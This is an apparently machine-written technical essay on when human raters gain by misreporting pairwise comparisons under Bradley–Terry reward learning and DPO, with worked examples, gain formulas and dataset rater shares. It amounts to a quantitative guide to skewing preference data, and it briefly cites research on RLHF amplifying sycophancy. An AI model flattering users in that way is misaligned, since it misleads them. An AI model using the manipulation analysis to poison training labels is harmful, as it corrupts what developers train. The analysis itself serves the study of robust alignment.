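# When misreporting pairwise comparisons pays off under Bradley–Terry reward learning

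## Bradley–Terry reward learning and what counts as misreporting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers show someone two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to estimate a numerical score, the reward, for any response, then train the model further to make high-reward responses more likely. The estimate usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952.

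In the usual statistical reading of this procedure, each response has one true quality, and each choice is a noisy measurement of it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this reading treats the people choosing as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. But some of them may care how the model turns out. In what follows, a rater is a person or organization that labels pairs of responses and cares which responses the trained model gives. Such a rater might do better by reporting choices that differ from their real preferences, much as a voter sometimes does better by voting for someone other than their favourite candidate. To say when misreporting helps, and by how much, one has to know what the procedure does with a label and what an honest label would have been, which is less obvious than it sounds.

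Suppose one prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, and fifteen raters each compare every pair once, which makes 45 comparisons. Eleven raters rank A above B above C, and the other four rank them in reverse. Everyone votes for the response they prefer, so A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each by 11 votes to 4.

### From comparisons to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that

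P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards mean even odds. A gap of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) means odds of two to one, and a gap of 5 means that the better response wins 99.3% of the time. Only gaps matter. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, so analysts pick a convention, such as making the rewards sum to zero, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list among the common choices.

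Maximum likelihood then picks the rewards under which the observed choices are most probable. Equivalently, it minimizes the pooled loss

L(r) = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

All 45 comparisons go into one sum, and no term includes the identity of the rater who made the comparison. The result is a pooled reward model, meaning one Bradley–Terry reward function for all raters' comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context", which is something that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model.

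The minimum has a simple property that does much of the work in any analysis of misreporting. Differentiate L with respect to r(y). Each comparison that involves y contributes the predicted probability that y wins it, minus 1 if y did win and minus 0 if it lost. At the minimum these contributions add up to zero, so for every response

predicted number of wins for y = observed number of wins for y.

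In the example, A wins 22 of its 30 comparisons, B wins 15 and C wins 8. The fitted rewards are 0.693 for A, 0 for B and −0.693 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that A beats B 10 times in 15 (odds of two to one), A beats C 12 times in 15 (four to one), and B beats C 10 times in 15. That gives A 10 + 12 = 22 wins, B 5 + 10 = 15 and C 3 + 5 = 8. These totals match the data exactly, but the model gets every pair wrong, since each pair actually split 11 to 4. A model with one number per response cannot represent two camps with opposite rankings, so the fit preserves only the win totals.

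So once the compared pairs are fixed, a label affects the fitted rewards only by changing the win totals of its two responses. Halpern and colleagues prove the same condition in terms of average win rates and trace it through Ford and through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo. The condition also implies that if every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count.

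Two qualifications matter later on. The minimum does not always exist. Had all fifteen raters put A first, A would have won 30 comparisons out of 30, and no finite reward predicts that; the estimate runs off to infinity. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition, due to Ford in 1957: however one divides the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. Developers and theorists can avoid the problem with a reward penalty, adding (ρ/2) times the sum of squared rewards to the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a penalty of this type to guarantee a unique solution. With it, the condition becomes

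predicted wins for y = observed wins for y − ρ·r(y),

so the fit predicts slightly too few wins for responses with positive rewards and slightly too many for those with negative ones.

The other qualification is that a real reward model does not learn a separate number for each response. It is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer has been replaced with one that gives a single score, and it uses the same parameters for every prompt. When the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the condition holds only in a weaker form, in which each feature's total over the predicted winners equals its total over the actual winners. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of pooled RLHF on this version in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. With shared features, a false label about one response also changes the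 reward of any other response that has those features. The example with free rewards leaves out this effect, which makes it a significant simplification.

### From rewards to a policy

Raters never meet the rewards. They meet the policy, which is the trained model viewed as a probability for each response to each prompt. In the usual formulation, the developer chooses the policy π that maximizes

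expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The KL strength β sets the price of moving away from the reference, so a larger β means a smaller departure. (Conventions differ. The β of Halpern and colleagues is the inverse of this one, and a large value in their notation means a large departure.)

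Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation of the solution. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled.

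Suppose the model, before this training, gives A with probability 0.2, B with 0.3 and C with 0.5. The fitted rewards then lead to these policies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed wins out of 30 | 22 | 15 | 8 |
| Fitted reward | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Reference probability | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Policy at β = 1 | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |
| Policy at β = 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
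| Policy at β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

At β = 1, the reference policy's tendency to give C still affects the model's responses, but at β = 0.1 it has little effect and the model nearly always gives A. As β goes to zero, the model's policy approaches the top-response policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward.

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. In place of r(y), the loss contains

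h(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

and in every other respect it is the pooled loss above. One might expect this to change what a rater can achieve. In the simple setting it changes nothing, and the reason is short. Let every response have its own free parameter and a positive reference probability. Then, as π ranges over all policies that give each response some probability, the gaps between the values of h take every possible combination. DPO therefore minimizes the same function over the same gaps as reward-model training, and it finds the same gaps. The levels can differ, because probabilities must sum to one and this fixes the constant in h. The constant cancels when one converts back to a policy.

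In the example, at β = 0.5, the policy in the table has h equal to 0.59, −0.10 and −0.79, which are the fitted rewards minus 0.10 each, so running DPO on the 45 comparisons to its minimum would give that policy directly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that when raters disagree, DPO inherits the aggregation problem of the pooled reward model, since it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and has no theory of whose preferences count. The equivalence requires free parameters and a finite minimum, and the two methods can give different results when responses share parameters.

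### The rater's utility and the gain

Let u(y) be how much a particular rater values response y. The rater's utility under a policy is the average

U(π) = sum over responses of π(y) · u(y),

averaged again over prompts if there are several. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define utility in essentially this way. They contrast it with earlier work in which raters try to move the reward estimate itself, and argue that people care about what the model ends up doing. This matters for the arithmetic. A lie can shift a reward considerably and leave the policy almost where it was, for instance when the response already has a probability close to one.

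The gain from a misreport is the rater's true utility under the policy trained on the misreport, minus their true utility under the policy trained on their truthful report, with everyone else's labels held fixed. It is therefore always in units of the rater's true utility. For example, suppose one of the four raters in the minority has utilities 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. If this rater reports truthfully, their utility under the policy at β = 0.5 is 0.245 × 1 + 0.102 × 2 = 0.449. If they instead copy the majority on all three pairs, every pair splits 12 to 3, the fitted rewards become 0.971, 0 and −0.971, and the policy gives A with probability 0.790, B with 0.170 and C with 0.041. The rater's utility falls to 0.251, so the gain is −0.198 and the rater would not choose this misreport.

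A training procedure is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a looser version, ε-strategyproofness, in which a rater can gain at most ε by misreporting. They prove that two published training methods are not strategyproof, but both were designed for raters with diverse preferences, and neither is the plain pooled model. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more direct argument for the pooled model. It ranks responses by Borda count, and voting theorists have long known that voters can have reason to misreport under Borda count. This argument establishes that a rater can gain by misreporting, but not how large the gain can be.

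Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a seemingly contrary result, that pooled RLHF, which they call anonymous RLHF, becomes strategyproof when raters always choose the response they prefer. The result depends on their assumption that the trained model faces pairs of options drawn from the same distribution as the training pairs, and picks y over y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). By the first-order condition, such a model does as well for each rater as a procedure that draws a rater at random for each pair and follows that rater's label.

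With free rewards, one can check this by hand. Over the 45 pairs, the expected utility of the minority rater above is the sum of each response's wins times its utility, or 22 × 0 + 15 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 31. A false vote for B over C moves one win from C to B and lowers the sum to 30. Every false label lowers the sum by the utility difference between the two responses, so no combination of false labels can raise it.

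The KL-regularized policy depends on exponentials of the rewards, so it does not have this additive form, and changing one label moves the rewards of all three responses by unequal amounts. The theorem is correct but does not cover this policy. Strategyproofness depends on the whole process from labels to behaviour, so the same reward fit can be strategyproof with one kind of deployment but not another.

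### Two benchmarks of truth

The gain compares a misreport with a truthful report, and the literature has two versions of the latter.

In the stochastic version, which Kleine Buening and colleagues use as their benchmark, a truthful rater samples labels with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The rater with utilities 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C picks C over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and C over A with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Choices are noisier when the responses are closer in value. In the deterministic version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues formalize, a truthful rater always picks the response with the higher utility, and ties are split evenly. The pooled data look random only because different raters, or the same rater in different circumstances, choose differently. The fifteen raters in the example choose deterministically.

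Pooled comparisons can't distinguish disagreement between raters from randomness in each rater's choices. If A beats B in two thirds of comparisons, two thirds of raters may always choose A while the rest always choose B, or every rater may prefer A by a reward difference of 0.693 and choose it two thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same rewards in both cases.

This difference matters a lot for a theory of misreporting. Suppose the same rater compares B and C ten times and chooses C every time. Under the deterministic benchmark, the rater is perfectly honest and the gain from misreporting is zero by definition. Under the stochastic benchmark, an honest rater would have chosen C only about seven times, so this rater is exaggerating by always choosing the response they prefer. The two benchmarks converge as preferences get stronger. At a utility difference of 5, an honest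 stochastic rater picks the better response 99.3% of the time, which leaves little room for exaggeration.

The scale of utility also plays a different role under each benchmark. Under the stochastic benchmark, it affects the labels we observe, because a utility difference of 1 fixes the odds of an honest label. Under the deterministic benchmark, honest labels depend only on how the labeler ranks the responses, and the size of the utility differences matters only for computing the gain from misreporting.

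It is hard to say in general which benchmark is more realistic. An organization that labels according to a written policy is probably closer to the deterministic one. A person judging two similar answers in a hurry surely chooses with some randomness, but that randomness may not have the Bradley–Terry form. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions time pressure and ambiguity, and adds that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Neither benchmark accounts for this last error, which is systematic.

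Because the benchmark is stochastic, a definition of misreporting must also specify whether the rater decides to misreport before or after the labels are drawn. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition, the rater first chooses a reward function to imitate, true or false, and the labels are then sampled with that function's probabilities. The rater therefore compares the expected utility of truth and misreporting before any label is drawn. The definition excludes drawing honest labels and then choosing which to flip because, they argue, a definition over the realized labels would blur strategic manipulation with "post hoc noise correction".

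The ten comparisons of B and C illustrate this. The rater prefers C and has a 0.73 chance of choosing it each time, so at least one of the ten honest labels will favour B in about 96% of cases. Changing that label to C would usually raise the rater's utility, and it would also make the record a better guide to what the rater wants, so it is odd to call the change a lie. A definition of misreporting based on realized labels would still count it as a profitable deviation from truth. Nearly every rater would have such a deviation available nearly all the time, because honest sampling produces some labels that go against the rater's preference by chance.

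Defining misreporting over probabilities excludes such accidents, but exaggeration still counts as misreporting. For example, a rater can label as if every difference in reward were a hundred times larger, and the labels will then favour C almost every time. The definition also excludes lies that depend on how the draw came out, and patterns of labels that no single reward function could generate, such as steadily favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. Real raters can do both, so a proof that no misreport of this kind pays would not cover everything they might do. The restriction does not matter for showing that misreporting can pay, because any profitable lie the definition allows is also open to a real rater.

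### How much current training works this way

Pooled Bradley–Terry training is still the default for learning from preferences. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says that almost everyone trains with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response. Alternatives such as thumbs-up labels or written critiques are not widely used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the Bradley–Terry objective the most common one for reward models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents it as the standard architecture, with reward models from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. These are practitioners' and textbook authors' judgments. Nobody outside the large companies can count how often the method is used because, as Lambert also notes, industrial RLHF is closed.

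Bradley–Terry reward learning is now used for a narrower range of tasks, however. For mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer, developers increasingly let the program supply the reward, which leaves raters no labels to falsify. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and keeping learned reward models for those that can't be checked, such as open-ended helpfulness. The remaining tasks mostly involve taste, tone and judgment, where raters are more likely to disagree sincerely.

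Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting. In the example, this would turn all three 11-to-4 splits into outright wins. A would be unbeaten, and without a reward penalty its estimated reward would have no finite value. A single rater's label would matter only if it tipped a majority, whereas in the pooled loss with individual labels, every label moves the win totals by one.

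## How a rater's share of the data sets the size of the effect

One extra win matters more among ten comparisons than among ten thousand. To see how much more, take a single prompt with two responses, A and B. One rater supplies a share s of the comparisons and chooses A at rate q. Everyone else, taken together, chooses A at rate p₀. The fraction of comparisons that A wins is then

p = s·q + (1 − s)·p₀.

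With two responses, matching the win totals means matching this one number, so σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p. Solving for the reward difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same result and calls it an equivalence to majority voting. The name is slightly inaccurate because the fitted model reproduces the fraction of votes, say 60% for A, and only a policy that always picks the top response would then choose A every time. The result also requires each pair to have its own reward difference. In the earlier three-response example, the pairs had to share rewards, and the model got every pair wrong.

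Subtracting p₀ from both sides of the pooling formula gives p − p₀ = s(q − p₀). The rater therefore shifts the pooled win rate by their share of the data times the difference between their own win rate and the other raters', so a rater whose rate matches the others' has no effect at any share. If the others choose A 40% of the time, a rater with a tenth of the data who always chooses A raises the pooled rate to 46%.

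### Why the reward moves most near unanimity

The win rate responds to q at the constant slope s. The reward difference does not. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/(p(1 − p)), so its slope in q is

s / (p(1 − p)).

The effect is 4s when the pool is evenly split and about 101s when 99% of comparisons favour A. The table shows what happens when a rater with 5% of the data switches from always choosing B to always choosing A.

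| Others choose A | Pooled rate, before and after | Reward difference, before and after | Change in reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5%, 52.5% | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 90.3%, 95.3% | 2.23, 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 99% | 94.1%, 99.1% | 2.76, 4.65 | 1.89 |

The pooled rate rises by five points in every row, but the reward difference moves over nine times as far in the last row as in the first. The reason is that the reward difference is the logarithm of a ratio, wins over losses. If A has lost 2 comparisons out of 100, turning one of those losses into a win takes the ratio from 49 to 99. From an even split, the same change takes it from 1 to 1.04. (A reward penalty dampens the effect near unanimity.)

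A large change in the reward doesn't necessarily benefit the rater. In the last two rows, a top-response policy already returns A, so the extra reward changes nothing. Under a KL-regularized policy, the extra reward can still change the response probabilities, depending on β.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) give a related result about single labels in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*. They study a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry but also allows graded comparisons, such as "slightly better". They developed the theory for Tournesol, a platform whose contributors compare videos to decide which ones a recommender should show more often. They prove that adding a comparison to a fitted model leaves the scores unchanged if and only if the comparison equals the model's expected result for that pair.

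A win-or-lose label can never equal a predicted probability such as 90%, so every label moves the scores a little. If there are two responses, and A has 90 wins and B has 10, one more vote for A raises the reward difference by log(91/90) = 0.011, and one more vote for B lowers it by log(11/10) = 0.095. The model gave A a probability of 0.9, so a vote for A differs from the prediction by 0.1 and a vote for B by 0.9. The changes in the reward difference are roughly proportional to these gaps, so they cancel almost exactly for a rater who votes for A nine times in ten. A rater who mostly repeats the consensus therefore has very little effect on the scores, whether the labels are honest or false.

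Fageot and colleagues also bound the damage from any one label, partly because people misclick. With a Gaussian prior on the scores, which works like the reward penalty ρ, adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the whole list of scores by at most a constant. This constant is proportional to the variance of the prior, so it grows without limit as the prior weakens. Because the bound is per comparison, it is a thousand times as large for a rater with a thousand comparisons, so it protects better against accidents than against a determined rater with a lot of data.

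### The window in which misreporting pays

Under a top-response policy, the rater cares only whether p exceeds one half. Suppose the others choose A 40% of the time, and the rater prefers A mildly enough that a truthful report, in the stochastic version, would choose it 70% of the time. Telling the truth makes A win if

0.7s + 0.4(1 − s) > 0.5, which means s > 1/3.

Always choosing A makes A win if

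s + 0.4(1 − s) > 0.5, which means s > 1/6.

If the rater supplies less than a sixth of the data, they cannot get A whatever they report. With more than a third, they get A by reporting honestly. Misreporting changes the outcome only when their share is between a sixth and a third. At exactly a sixth or a third, the pool is tied.

In general, when p₀ < ½ < q, the window runs from (½ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) to (½ − p₀)/(q − p₀).

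| Others choose A | Always choosing A wins above | Honesty at q = 0.7 wins above | Honesty at q = 0.9 wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 60.0% | 42.9% |
| 5% | 47.4% | 69.2% | 52.9% |

The lower edge never passes one half, since a rater with most of the data can outvote everyone. It can be very low when the others are nearly tied. The upper edge falls as the rater's preference gets stronger, because a strong honest preference already looks like exaggeration. Under the deterministic benchmark q is 1 and there is no window at all. There is something slightly comforting here. A truthful q of 0.9 corresponds to a utility difference of 2.20, and a truthful q of 0.55 to a difference of only 0.20, so the window is widest for the raters who have least at stake. (How much they gain inside it is a matter for the analysis of exaggeration.)

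These edges are sharp only when there is so much data that the observed rates equal the underlying ones. With 100 comparisons, p₀ = 0.4 and q = 0.7 as before, and ties broken by a coin toss, a rater who supplies 25 of the comparisons is inside the window, and always choosing A raises the chance that A wins from about 30% to about 88%. A rater who supplies only 10 would be powerless in a large dataset, but here the same misreport raises the chance from about 8% to about 20%, because the others' choices sometimes fall close enough to a tie by chance for the misreport to change the winner. With 1,000 comparisons and the same 10% share, the chance is 0.3% even if the rater always chooses A. A rater with a small share therefore has more reason to misreport when there are few comparisons.

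*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* shows how a real network behaves when raters with unequal shares of the data conflict. It uses the TL;DR data, human choices between summaries of Reddit posts that OpenAI researchers collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The experiment simulates opposed preferences for the ten busiest raters. Seven always prefer the longer summary, and the other three, who supply 28.7% of the training comparisons, always prefer the shorter. With p₀ = 0 and q = 1, the formula gives a threshold of one half, so a pooled model should always rank the longer summary first and never agree with the minority. Ordinary DPO agreed with the minority raters 25% of the time and with the majority raters 75%. With forty raters and a minority share of 32.2%, the figures were 31% and 68%.

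These numbers more likely reflect a network that learned the length rule imperfectly from conflicting labels than influence in proportion to share. They measure only which summary ranks higher, and on that measure a minority share of 29% should have no effect. If the network did learn the rule imperfectly, the thresholds describe the minimum of the loss better than they describe a network after two passes through the data.

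### The share of all comparisons and the share on one prompt

So far s has been the rater's share of the comparisons between A and B. In many preference datasets that share is 100%. PRISM, for example, is a dataset of conversations in which participants judge competing models' answers. Each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out. When an item has only one rater, p = q.

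This power has little direct effect, because people rarely send a deployed model the same prompt again. A label on one prompt matters mainly because the reward model shares its parameters across prompts, which lets it predict preferences for pairs nobody has compared, as Fang and colleagues note.

The two-response formula still holds after this change in a simple case. Suppose the responses in every pair differ only in that one contains a disclaimer, and the reward is w for a disclaimer and 0 otherwise. Whatever the prompt, each comparison then adds log(1 + exp(−w)) to the loss if the response with the disclaimer wins and log(1 + exp(w)) if it loses. This is the two-response loss with w in place of r(A) − r(B). The window is also the same, provided s now means the rater's share of the comparisons that bear on disclaimers.

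That share can be far from the rater's share of the dataset. On compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, visitors compare two anonymous models' answers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, count 259 Latin prompts among more than 600,000. Someone who wrote and judged 26 of those would account for a tenth of the Latin data but less than 0.01% of the total. Whether this would give them any special influence over Latin answers depends on how far the reward model treats Latin separately from other languages.

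The previous section covered a result from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who prove that pooled training matches following a randomly drawn rater. The proof requires each rater's labeling weight to be the same on every query, so it does not apply when a rater labels only Latin prompts.

A rater can most easily tip the pool on features that nobody cares about. When two responses differ only in such a feature, the other raters are indifferent, so p₀ = 0.5, the lower edge of the window is zero, and any share of the data above zero is enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this kind of feature in their worst case, where one labeler who disagrees strongly with all the others sways the policy by overstating a preference on a dimension that is irrelevant to everyone's utility, including the labeler's own. This can benefit the labeler if the responses with a lot of that feature are also ones the labeler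 likes for other reasons. They prove the result for a pessimistic method of welfare maximization, not for the plain pooled model, but the same calculation for indifferent raters applies to both.

When responses share parameters, even the direction of a label's effect is uncertain. In the free-reward model, a vote for A always raises A's score, and Fageot and colleagues prove this for their whole family of models. But Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, observed that training a language model to prefer one response over another can lower the probability of the preferred one. They prove that a weaker property, local pairwise monotonicity, still holds under mild assumptions. Roughly, a small push in favour of a response improves its position relative to the one it beat, though both can fall while a third rises. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025),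 in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give conditions on the features under which certain linear reward models avoid the problem. Language models have no such guarantee, so a rater who relies on the two-response formula for a real system risks misjudging a label's effect.

Some datasets give several raters the same pair. *Whose Gold?* reports that MultiPref has four annotations for each of its 10,461 pairs, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports three to five annotators per pair for HelpSteer2. One rater's share of a pair is then between 20% and 33%, which is inside the window for p₀ = 0.4 and q = 0.7. With only four labels, though, the result depends mostly on chance. If the other three raters each choose A with probability 0.4, A gets the higher reward 46% of the time when the fourth rater is honest (counting ties as half) and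 57% of the time when that rater always chooses A.

### How large are real shares?

Public datasets vary widely in how concentrated the labeling is. Older ones relied on small groups. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, *WebGPT* (2021) reports 56 contractors, of whom the top five provided around 50% of the data. Those five averaged 10% each, and the other 51 about 1% each. The data includes demonstrations as well as comparisons, so shares of the comparisons alone could differ. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers provided about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. For the TL;DR summaries, *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) reports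 76 annotators and 64,832 rated pairs. The ten busiest training raters in the experiment above supplied 30% of its evaluation comparisons, or 3% each on average.

Newer datasets spread the comparisons more widely among raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) introduces Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. The median person made 67 comparisons, or 0.03% of the total. The most active person completed 249 conversations, which is roughly 640 comparisons, or 0.3%, at the median of about 2.6 comparisons per conversation. Zhang and colleagues also list PRISM, which has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, with a median of 19 each, or 0.07%.

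Public voting sites have many occasional voters and a few frequent ones. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. Of 13,383 users, only 115 had voted at least 25 times. They averaged 59 distinct queries each, and the most active had 380. Every other user voted at least once, so the dataset must hold at least 20,000 votes, and the most active user supplied at most about 2% of them.

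The last column below shows how often the other raters must already choose A for a rater with share s, who always chooses A, to tip the pooled majority to A. Solving the lower edge of the window for p₀ gives this threshold, (½ − s)/(1 − s).

| Dataset | Raters | Mean share | Share of the busiest raters | Others' rate for A that the busiest can tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 1.8% | 10% (average of top 5) | 44.4% |
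| HH | 115 | 0.9% | 4% (average of top 20 or so) | 47.9% |
| TL;DR | 76 | 1.3% | 3% (average of 10) | 48.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 | 0.007% | at most about 2% | 49.0% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 0.03% | about 0.3% (top 1) | 49.9% |

A typical rater in any of these datasets can change the result only on questions where everyone else is within about a percentage point of a tie. One of WebGPT's top five contractors could have overturned a margin of 11 points, 44.4 to 55.6. It is harder to know how often the other raters are that close. *Diverging Preferences* finds clear disagreement about which response is better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, which suggests that contested questions are common. However, a split among four people is weak evidence that a larger group would split evenly.

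A labeling company may be a better unit than an individual rater, though. In the WebGPT data, 46 of the contractors came through one company, Surge AI, and supplied around 75% of the data. A company that trained its contractors to a single standard would act as one rater with that share. With s = 0.75 and an honest q of 0.7, the pooling formula has A winning 52.5% of comparisons even if everyone else always chooses B, so the company would have no need to exaggerate under a top-response policy.

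Outsiders cannot do this calculation for some of the largest collections. Newer Arena data omit the voter's identity, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that one person may have cast many of the votes. compar:IA, whose votes Termignon and colleagues publish, had more than 250,000 votes and 300,000 unique visitors by February 2026. It requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, so a person who returned every day would appear as a different visitor each time.

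## Exaggerating: always choosing the favoured response

Suppose a rater values A one unit above B and labels truthfully in the stochastic version. In 100 comparisons, they will vote for A about 73 times and B about 27. Fitting to those labels alone gives a reward difference of log(73/27) = 0.99, close to the true value of 1. If the rater had voted for B only once, the difference would be log(99) = 4.6, and with no votes for B it would have no finite value. The 27 votes for B, which individually look like mistakes, are the only evidence in the data that the preference is mild.

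*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference, not its strength. The Bradley–Terry model infers strength by assuming that choices are noisier when the options are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this assumption to the Luce–Shepard choice rule, a psychological model from the 1950s. The assumption gives rare votes a lot of influence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers agreeing with the user can win almost every comparison with other answers and still have a lower average reward, because it takes very large reward differences to explain the few losses.

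A rater who exaggerates always votes for the response they prefer. Each label is therefore true to their preference, but together the labels overstate how strong that preference is.

### The gain with two responses

Take two responses, β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy then gives A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), which equals the pooled win rate p = s·q + (1 − s)·p₀. Let d be the amount by which the rater truly values A above B. A truthful rater votes for A at rate q = σ(d), and an exaggerating rater at rate 1. Exaggerating therefore raises the probability of A by s·(1 − σ(d)), or s/(1 + e^d). Moving probability from B to A is worth d per unit, so

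gain = s·d / (1 + e^d).

The gain does not depend on the other raters' rate p₀, so in this setting the rater can calculate it without knowing how anyone else votes.

| True difference d | Truthful rate for A | Gain divided by s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 78.2% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 |

Exaggerating gains little for a nearly indifferent rater, who has many contrary votes to withhold but hardly cares about the result. It also gains little for a very decided rater, who cares a lot but has almost no contrary votes to withhold. The gain is largest at d = 1 + e^(−d), or d ≈ 1.278, where its derivative is zero and it equals s·(d − 1), about 0.28s.

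The gain is small for most real shares of the data. It is at most 0.028 for one of WebGPT's top five contractors, with about 10% of the data, and less than 0.0001 for the median person in Community Alignment. One unit is the utility difference at which a truthful rater chooses the favoured response 73% of the time, so even the WebGPT contractor gains at most about a thirty-sixth of a fairly mild preference.

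Exaggerating can harm others much more than it helps the rater who does it. Suppose four raters have equal shares. One values A above B by 5, and the other three value B above A by only 0.2. If all four are truthful, the policy gives A with probability 0.586, because the three mild raters often choose A. If one of those three always chooses B instead, the probability falls to 0.473. That rater gains 0.02, and the rater who strongly prefers A loses 0.56.

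Under a top-response policy, the gain is d inside the window described in the previous section and zero outside it. With p₀ = 0.4, s = 0.25 and a truthful q of 0.7, the gain is 0.85, compared with 0.06 at β = 1. The two policies are closer on average, because exaggerating changes the top response only when p₀ falls in a band of width s(1 − q)/(1 − s). If the rater considers every p₀ from 0 to 1 equally likely, the expected gain is the formula above divided by 1 − s, which is nearly the same when s is small.

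### Where real raters might fall on the curve

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how noisy people's choices are. Participants compared chatbot answers that used their personal information with answers that didn't, and marked each preference as slight or strong. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, and preferred the same answer in 17 of 29 cases where the first preference was slight (59%) and in 34 of 46 where it was strong (74%).

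These rates imply utility differences if choices follow Bradley–Terry and all pairs within each group have the same difference. Someone who picks their preferred answer with probability q repeats a choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². The two repeat rates then give q ≈ 0.71 and q ≈ 0.85, or utility differences of about 0.9 and 1.7. At both differences, the gain is roughly 0.26s, which is near the peak of the gain curve.

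I would not rely heavily on this result, because 17 out of 29 is compatible with chance, and a second answer of "about the same" seems to count as a change, which makes raters look less consistent than they are. Still, it suggests that ordinary raters could exaggerate considerably, even about preferences they call strong.

The ceiling of 0.28s also requires choice frequencies to reflect how much is at stake, and Whitfill and Slocum argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that they often don't. People almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over one with it, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equal. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much labelers would pay for the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared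 error than one trained on the choices alone.

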